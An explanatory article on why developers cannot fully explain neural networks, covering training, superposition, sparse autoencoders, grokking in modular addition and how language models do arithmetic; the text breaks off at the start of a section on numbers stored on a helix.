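# Why the developers of large neural networks cannot fully explain how they work or how they become more capable

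## How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a sentence or an image, and computes an output, such as the next word or the name of an object, through long chains of multiplication and addition. Programmers write the code for these calculations, but an automatic procedure called training sets the adjustable numbers. It changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to those in a large set of examples. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

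The developers of such a model can read every number in it, but for most of what the model does, nobody can say how those numbers produce the behaviour. This condition is called opacity, as distinct from secrecy. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to remedy it, studies the internal computations by which a network produces its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) attributes opacity to the fact that developers design the training process but do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases do not.

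### Weights, neurons and layers

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. With a ReLU, inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3 give an activation of 0.7. If the second weight were −3, the sum would be −2 and the activation would be zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

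A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or numbers. Llama 3 8B, one of the models studied in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that alternates attention layers with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes how relevant the earlier positions are and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. An MLP layer contains neurons of the kind just described and works on each position separately.

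Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

vector after a block = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The vector at the top of the stack is therefore the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) call this view central to the field because it lets researchers ask what each part contributed to the total.

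At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 points above another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

### What a training step does

Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 0.11 if it was 0.9.

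Gradient descent is the method that reduces the loss. For every weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This set of rates is the gradient, and the procedure moves each weight a small step the opposite way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

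where θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

An example with one neuron and two weights shows what the rule does. The neuron's output is the first input times w₁ plus the second input times w₂, and the weights start at arbitrary values of 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is the squared difference between output and target, and the learning rate η is 0.05. The first training example has inputs 2 and 1 and target 3. The output is 1.2, which is 1.8 too low. The gradient is −7.2 for w₁ and −3.6 for w₂, so the weights rise by 0.36 and 0.18.

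| Inputs | Target | Output before the step | Loss before the step | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 3.24 | 0.86 and 0.38 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.06 and 0.98 |

With weights of exactly 1 and 1, this neuron would add its two inputs, and two steps have brought it close. Given 26 and 17, it now outputs 44.2, and more steps on the same two examples would bring that down to 43. The code contains no instruction to add. It moved the weights towards 1 and 1 because the targets were sums, and it would have moved them towards 1 and −1 if the targets had been differences.

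The result of a training step is easy to read when there are only two weights, but in a large model each step changes billions of them, by amounts that no person chose or checks, and training repeats the step over a vast amount of text. In the first stage, pretraining, the task at every position is to predict the next token. Nobody marks up the text with rules of grammar or arithmetic; any change that improves the prediction lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model generates answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a calculation is right. Such a check does not directly constrain how the model reaches the answer. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse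 circuits* (2025) says that "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

### Three ways to add 26 and 17

A network trained on sums does not have to learn a general method of addition, because quite different computations can give the same answer.

A network that correctly answers "26 + 17" may have memorised the answer, storing a link from "26 + 17" to "43" that is useless for 26 + 18. Or it may use an algorithm, a short general procedure that gives the right answer for every input of its kind. Children learn one such algorithm, column addition. They add 6 and 7 to get 13, write 3 and carry 1, then add 2, 1 and 1 to get 4.

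A third possibility is a set of heuristics, simple learned rules that each respond to one pattern in the input and push the output towards certain answers. A heuristic need not always be right. One rule might respond when the first number is between 25 and 29 and the second is between 15 and 19, and raise the logits of the numbers from 40 to 48. Another might respond to a 6 and a 7 as last digits and raise the logits of all numbers that end in 3. Neither rule computes a sum, but 43 is the only number whose logit both rules raise. Many such rules, acting together without a single procedure to coordinate them, make up a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the language models they studied do arithmetic this way, rather than by a robust algorithm or memorisation.

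The distinction between an algorithm and a collection of narrow rules is less sharp than the definitions suggest. If a network had range rules and last-digit rules for every pair of numbers, and none ever misfired, one could fairly call the collection an oddly organised algorithm. The practical concern is whether the rules still work on inputs unlike those in training, which a test on familiar inputs cannot establish. In examples collected by Sharkey and colleagues, some image-recognition networks identify elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the shape of the animal, and some identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them in photographs. Both rules work well on ordinary pictures, so a test score alone would not reveal them.

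### Three things a developer may fail to explain

The developers of a model that can add may not know how it computes a sum. Even if they work out its method, they may not know why training produced that method rather than another. And even if they know both, they may not be able to predict what new abilities the next, larger model will have.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require, argue that such questions must be kept separate. They write that most interpretability research examines why a finished model gave a certain output for a certain input, and rarely why the model developed the behaviour in the first place. They find one clear success in prediction, which is that developers can forecast a model's final pretraining loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and computing budget. Recent work has extended such forecasts to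 some benchmarks. Researchers seldom make predictions about most other properties before training starts.

When a text contains the sequence "A B C" and later "A B" again, a language model tends to predict C. The mechanism behind this is well studied. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a pair of attention heads that together locate the earlier "A B" and copy what followed it. The pair is a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that carries out one task, and the head that does the copying is called an induction head.

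To learn how the circuit developed, the team examined copies of the model saved at successive points in training. According to Barez and colleagues' account of the work, induction heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. In the same window, the models became sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text. Because the timing alone was weak evidence of cause, the team also altered the architecture so that the circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models improved earlier. These results are good evidence that the circuit's formation caused the improvement.

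The overall loss showed only a small bump. It averages over thousands of skills, so many sudden gains at different moments can add up to a smooth curve. Even someone who had forecast the loss perfectly would not have known that this ability was coming.

### Why access to every weight is not an explanation

Neural networks are easier to measure than almost anything else scientists study. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step of training, and that the equations of the process are known exactly. They therefore call the obstacle "complexity" rather than "opacity", a word they keep for things hidden from view. They differ only in vocabulary from those who call networks opaque, and agree that no unified scientific account explains why or how these networks perform as they do.

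Large neural networks are hard to explain partly because of their size. Llama 3 8B is small by current standards, but a person reading one of its 8 billion weights per second would need about 250 years to read them all. Reading them would not help much, because a weight has an effect only in combination with others. OpenAI notes that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others.

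A feature is a pattern of activity in a network that stands for one concept or property, such as "is written in French". If each feature had its own neuron, describing a network neuron by neuron would be tedious but straightforward. Some neurons come close to this, but many others respond to several things that look unrelated to a human observer. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One concept may also involve many neurons. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an Anthropic information sheet for businesses, compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which, apart from exceptions like "I", mean nothing until they stand next to others. The comparison somewhat understates the researchers' difficulty, because a reader of English already knows the words.

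The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than the network has neurons or dimensions to hold them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

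Features can share dimensions with few errors if each is rarely present. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, a reading along either neighbour's direction picks up a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31, while the two more distant directions give −0.81. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading first removes the other false signals too, but shrinks the true one to 0.69. This works as long as only one feature is present. Two at once interfere with each other, but if each is present a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, any given pair occurs together in only one case in a hundred. The network can therefore represent three more features than it has dimensions, with occasional errors. Each of its two dimensions takes part in at least four of the five features, so neither has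 a meaning of its own.

A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If there are more features than neurons, some features must share neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes using the pigeonhole principle.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. The simplest, described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that a network with plenty of room may store its features in completely separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. Some researchers now also argue that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret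 than the standard view holds.

### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether the answer to a sum is odd. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In ablation, they switch off part of the network, or hold it at its average activity, and see what fails. In patching, they replace a part's activity with its activity from another input. For example, while a model processes 26 + 17, they might replace one layer's activity with that layer's activity from 52 + 11. If the answer shifts from 43 towards 63, the layer carries information that the answer depends on.

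Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to get round the problem of polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its loss penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many directions at once. Ideally, each direction corresponds to a single feature. Anthropic used this method to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. When its researchers amplified that direction, the model brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question.

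That is persuasive for the bridge, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable in general. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Biderman and colleagues note that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values can learn different features. A direction with a neat verbal label therefore still needs further testing, by intervention if possible.

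OpenAI researchers produced a finished explanation of one behaviour in language models they had trained to be easier to interpret. They forced the vast majority of the models' weights to be zero, so that each neuron had a few dozen connections. They then isolated the circuit that closes strings in Python code, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. One channel encodes single quotation marks and another encodes double ones. Two neurons in an early MLP layer turn these into a signal that a quotation mark is present and a signal for its type. A later attention layer copies the type to the current position, where the model predicts the matching mark. When the researchers removed everything else from the model, the circuit still worked, and when they deleted the circuit's few connections, the model failed at the task.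 The evidence that the model uses this algorithm is about as direct as such evidence gets. But these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

### How wide the gap is

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, admitted that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and said that people outside the field had good reason to worry about it. He gave the example of a model summarising a financial document. Nobody can say precisely why it chooses certain words, or why it sometimes makes a mistake despite usually being accurate. Amodei borrowed a phrase from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". As with a plant, people set the conditions for growth but cannot control the exact structure that results.

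The essay is partly an appeal, because Anthropic funds interpretability research and wants others to do the same, but its figures indicate how much remained unidentified. The company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, while Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of them. A list of features also does not show how they interact, and Anthropic had by then traced few of the circuits that connect them. Amodei nonetheless bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, but he worried that such models might arrive sooner.

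Writing a year and a half later, Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow. Most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model chose one particular token, but the behaviour people care about often spans thousands of tokens. The methods can also require a lot of computation. One leading method can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion weights, and the most capable models are far larger. Even when developers correctly understand a mechanism, they may not be able to control the behaviour it produces.

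Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, though about a different kind of knowledge. They expect a theory of training that resembles physics, one that accurately predicts coarse quantities such as average performance without following every weight. Such a theory could explain a good deal about how abilities arise and might help to forecast them. By design, it would not describe the particular rules inside a given network. The most complete accounts of such rules come from studies of very small networks, including one that learned to add numbers the way a clock adds hours.

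## A small network that learned modular addition

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus, much as the hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2.

Addition modulo p has only p × p possible questions, so researchers can test a network on every one. They have come closer to fully explaining how a network does this task than almost any other. They first became interested in it because networks learn it in an odd way.

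### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers of about 400,000 weights on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. They represented every number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They gave each network part of a table and tested it on the rest.

The network trained on half of the division table and got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved before step 100,000 and approached full accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The team named this pattern grokking. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, apparently by memorising them, and generalises to new ones much later. Anyone who stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could not learn division.

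The delay depended on the amount of data. In a task about reordering five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training examples and new ones rose almost together. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes the team tried. For modular addition, a plot of the output weights showed the numbers arranged in a ring. The ring was a clue to the network's method, but Power and colleagues did not work out what the method was.

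### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. It had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it, with weight decay, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The network fitted the training pairs early, and its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs.

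The network turns each number into an angle. It uses a frequency k, a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. With w = 2πk/p, the number a becomes the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). To add two numbers, the attention and MLP layers combine their coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

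sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. With a prime modulus such as 113, that happens only when c equals a + b modulo p. The network doesn't need to multiply activations together again for this last step, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c and the output weights can store them.

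For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each step of 1 is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The cosine of the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and its sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point with those coordinates lies at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 102.9, so the network needs no separate step to find the remainder.

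The scores for all seven candidates, at each of the three distinct frequencies, are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

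At k = 1 alone, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, fairly close to the right answer's score of 1. Modulo 113, the best wrong answers come much closer, scoring about 0.998 at any single frequency. But different wrong answers score well at different frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies gives only the right answer a high total. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

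They found these waves throughout the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activation. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95 percent of the variation in the logits. They then used ablations to test whether the network depended on the waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the signal was slightly hurting performance on this task.

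### Measuring progress before it shows

Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain why accuracy on new pairs rose so suddenly, and hoped the answer would help explain abilities that appear abruptly in larger models. They used a progress measure, an idea Boaz Barak and colleagues had introduced in 2022. A progress measure is a quantity that improves smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and is causally connected to it.

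They built two such measures from the algorithm. For the restricted loss, they deleted everything from the logits except the five key frequencies. The result is low if the trigonometric circuit can do the task alone. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the five key frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. That result is low if the network can still answer from memory. Saved copies of the network showed three phases:

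| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit formed well before the jump in accuracy. During those 8,000 epochs, the network gradually came to rely on the circuit for its training pairs, but the memorised answers still spoiled its output on new pairs. Weight decay favoured the circuit because it gives the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Once the circuit was complete, weight decay removed the memorised answers and accuracy on new pairs rose quickly.

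Nobody could have followed this progress the first time the network was trained, because both measures require the list of key frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network and then applied to earlier copies. They also tracked how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. This measure doesn't need the list, but someone using it must already know to look for waves, and the concentration rose sharply only during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that the measures applied to small networks on one task, and that they could not predict when the jump would come.

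Researchers still disagree about why grokking takes so long. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that some suspected the transformer design until simpler networks also grokked. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) instead traced the delay to the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, training loss typically looks like an L and test loss like a U. A network with large weights can fit the training data, but it generalises only when its weights are in a middle range, so a network that starts with large weights generalises only after they shrink. Using this explanation, the team produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on tasks like modular addition.

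The size of the weights may not fully explain the delay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar pressure, yet Power and colleagues saw grokking in a million-step run without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives delays without weight decay in a simple mathematical model, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still describes the length of the delay as a fundamental unresolved question. Researchers can therefore know a network's algorithm in great detail without agreeing on why training took so long to produce it.

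### The Clock and the Pizza

Training can also produce algorithms other than the trigonometric one described above. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and varied one part of the design. Some networks had normal attention, while others had constant attention, which gave every position the same weight whatever the input. The team concluded that the networks with normal attention used the trigonometric algorithm, which they called the Clock, while those with constant attention used another, the Pizza.

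Both methods begin with numbers on a circle. The Clock has to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, which normal attention makes possible. The Pizza only averages the two points, and the average lies inside the circle. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the average lies at 231.4 degrees. Twice that angle is 462.9 degrees, which again points to 2. The pair 1 + 1 also gives 2, and its average lies at 51.4 degrees, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices. The network has to find the right line regardless of which side of the centre the point is on. It can do so by taking absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

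The score for a candidate c is then approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks as the two inputs get closer to opposite sides of the circle, which weakens the signal. It is 0.90 for 5 + 4 modulo 7, but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, which also gives 2. On a circle with an even number of points, two opposite numbers average to the exact centre, which doesn't identify a slice. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it answered 32.8 percent of the questions correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4 percent correctly, and a Clock network with three answered all of them correctly.

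When the team gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched from one method to the other at a fairly sharp boundary, which moved with the width of the network. All these networks had perfect accuracy on new pairs, so testing their answers could not have revealed which method each one used. Only about 34 percent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in clean circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later work to analyze in detail.

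Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers have since challenged the division into Clock and Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only one candidate belongs to every group. The researchers predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments on several network designs matched this prediction.

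Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They trained 703 networks of each design and found that, with normal or constant attention, the neurons receive almost the same kind of input, a wave that depends on *a* plus a wave that depends on *b*. This gives the disc of the Pizza. They found the disc even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock.

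Their training settings differed from those of Nanda and colleagues, so the result does not settle what happened in the original network. But it casts doubt on the middle step of the original explanation, in which the network combines a and b. Both explanations include the circles, the small set of frequencies and the peak at the right answer. The most thoroughly decoded network in the field is therefore still open to reinterpretation, even though its task has fewer than 13,000 possible questions.

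The Pizza algorithm also partly resembles a bag of heuristics, because a single circle often fails and the network becomes reliable only by adding up the results from several. It still counts as an algorithm, since all the circles follow one formula and together cover every pair of inputs. Researchers have since found circular representations of numbers in large language models.

### Delayed generalisation in language models

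Grokking is harder to look for in the pretraining of a language model, because the model reads most of its text only once, learns many skills at the same time and has no fixed set of test questions that match its training examples.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, and compared this with the model's scores on benchmarks in maths, code, common sense and science. Scores generally rose after memorisation, but at different times for different groups of text and questions, and the researchers found no single jump like the one in modular addition.

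After the loss on a group of texts levelled off, related texts increasingly passed through the same experts. This similarity correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, above 0.92 in absolute value in all four areas, while training loss predicted accuracy poorly. However, those figures come from fewer than ten copies of one model. Li and colleagues also note that a model may have a low loss on text it has not yet read, which makes "memorised" a loose description.

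*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection. Li and colleagues gave each copy some extra training before testing it, so pretraining alone may not account for the pattern. Muckatira and colleagues avoided this problem by testing grammar. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights and tested whether each gave a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as one containing "this sketch", than to the same sentence with "this sketches". They then separated the test pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

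For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80 percent accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on pairs with a familiar phrase than on the others. The lag did not appear when the same pairs were divided at random. This is better evidence of delayed generalisation, but the delay was short. Power's network took about a thousand times as long to generalise as to fit its training examples, whereas these runs lasted only 2,000 steps. Only six of the benchmark's 67 patterns met the study's conditions, and one of the six showed no lag. The random divisions also did not control for how common the words were, so pairs with familiar phrases may simply have been easier.

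Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) give more direct evidence of hidden progress in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They looked for sudden gains without choosing a skill in advance. They divided each change in the weights into separate directions and calculated how much the movement along each direction lowered the loss on each token. Then they grouped tokens whose losses had fallen at the same time along the same direction.

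In a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers, one group consisted almost entirely of digits that required carrying a 1. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss did not reveal this skill. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups for particular grammatical constructions. The model improved abruptly on some of these while its ordinary loss curve was smooth. The method requires very frequent copies of the model and a lot of computation, so the team has applied it only to small models.

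Unlike the measures for modular addition, this method does not require researchers to know the algorithm first. But it too identifies a gain only after training has produced it. Barez and colleagues point out that if an ability can appear within a short stretch of training, tests on an intermediate copy of a model give limited assurance about the safety of the finished one.

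## How language models add two numbers

A large language model learns to add while learning to predict text, some of which contains sums. Researchers cannot test it on every possible question, as they could with the small networks that learned modular addition. Still, several teams have worked out parts of the method. The first detailed account described it as a bag of heuristics, or a collection of rules of thumb. Within months, another team studied two of the same models and concluded that they add using trigonometry.

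### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models with no special training in arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. A typical prompt was "226 − 68 =", and the model had to give the answer as a single token. The questions covered all four basic operations, with inputs from 0 to 300. To find the circuit, the team used only questions that the model answered correctly, because they wanted to know how it succeeds.

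To find the important parts, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output from another question, such as 21 + 17. They then measured how far the probabilities moved from the original answer, 158, towards 38.

Different parts of Llama 3 8B do different jobs when it adds two numbers. The first MLP layer adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, for example, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy this information to the last position. One head copies from the first number, one from the operation sign and one from the second number. MLP layers in the second half of the model do most of the remaining computation, and from layer 16 of 32 onwards a probe could read the correct answer at the last position.

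To check whether this circuit was enough, the researchers held every other part of the model at its average activity. They measured the result as

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means a model with every part held at its average. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1, and this one averaged 0.96 across the four operations. The measure slightly overstates performance, because a circuit that gives the correct answer a logit of 19 and a wrong answer 20 still gets most of the score.

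About 200 neurons in each of the circuit's later MLP layers, or 1.5 percent of each layer, were enough for high faithfulness, although the four arithmetic operations used partly different neurons.

### Weak rules that together favour 158

A neuron's output weights determine which logits it raises. Nikankin's team plotted the activation of each important neuron for every pair of inputs and found many patterns that a person can name. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

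The team defined several types of rule that a neuron might follow. Under some rules, a neuron responds to numbers in a range, to numbers with a particular remainder after division, or to a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Under others, it responds when the two inputs are equal or, in division, responds mainly to a small set of unrelated results. To match neurons with rules, a program listed all the questions to which a rule should apply and compared them with an equally long list of the questions that activated the neuron most. If the lists overlapped by at least 60 percent, the neuron counted as following the rule. By this test, 91 percent of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

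A simplified example shows how such rules can produce the answer to 226 − 68. It combines the range rule from layer 24 with two invented rules of the types just described. Each rule adds one point to the logit of every number that fits it.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 4 when divided by 7 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 151 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
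| 157 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |

Many numbers fit each rule, but only 158 fits all three. Its one-point lead makes it about 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable numbers. If five neurons followed each rule, the lead would be five points, and 158 would be about 150 times as probable as those numbers.

### Removing the rules

If the model depends on these rules, removing one should mainly harm accuracy on the questions to which it applies. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time and tested the model on 100 questions to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 percent on the questions to which the rule applied, and generally fell less on the others.

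Many answers survived because the remaining rules still favoured them. Some neurons also did not respond to some of the questions their rule covered, so switching them off did not affect those answers. The team therefore ran a second experiment in which they worked out which rules should apply to each question, then switched off the neurons that best matched several of those rules at once. Accuracy dropped much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that should not apply. The labels therefore helped to identify the neurons that a particular answer depended on.

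The labels work less well as a full description of those neurons. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) identified 320 neurons in Llama 3 8B whose removal cut addition accuracy from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. They then looked for rules about single digits of the result, such as "the answer ends in 6", but found one for only 66 of the 320 neurons. Some of the others may follow rules that this search left out, such as rules about ranges. Yet a classifier trained on the activations of all 320 neurons together identified the digits of the result with more than 90 percent accuracy. Much of the information was evidently in patterns that a list of each neuron's strongest responses does not capture.

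Nikankin's team suspected that the model answers incorrectly when too few rules apply to a question, so they compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The questions it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The difference was too small to predict reliably which sums the model would get wrong.

The team also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that the final set of rules built up gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that already had their final roles accounted for an average of 79 percent of the rules' contribution to performance. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers found no sign that the model had first relied on another method, the way the modular addition network first memorised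 answers. But because they started with the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, they could not determine how the ability first appeared or rule out an earlier period of memorisation.

### Numbers stored on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how a model represents a number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98 percent of the sums right, and the other two models got roughly 80 percent right.

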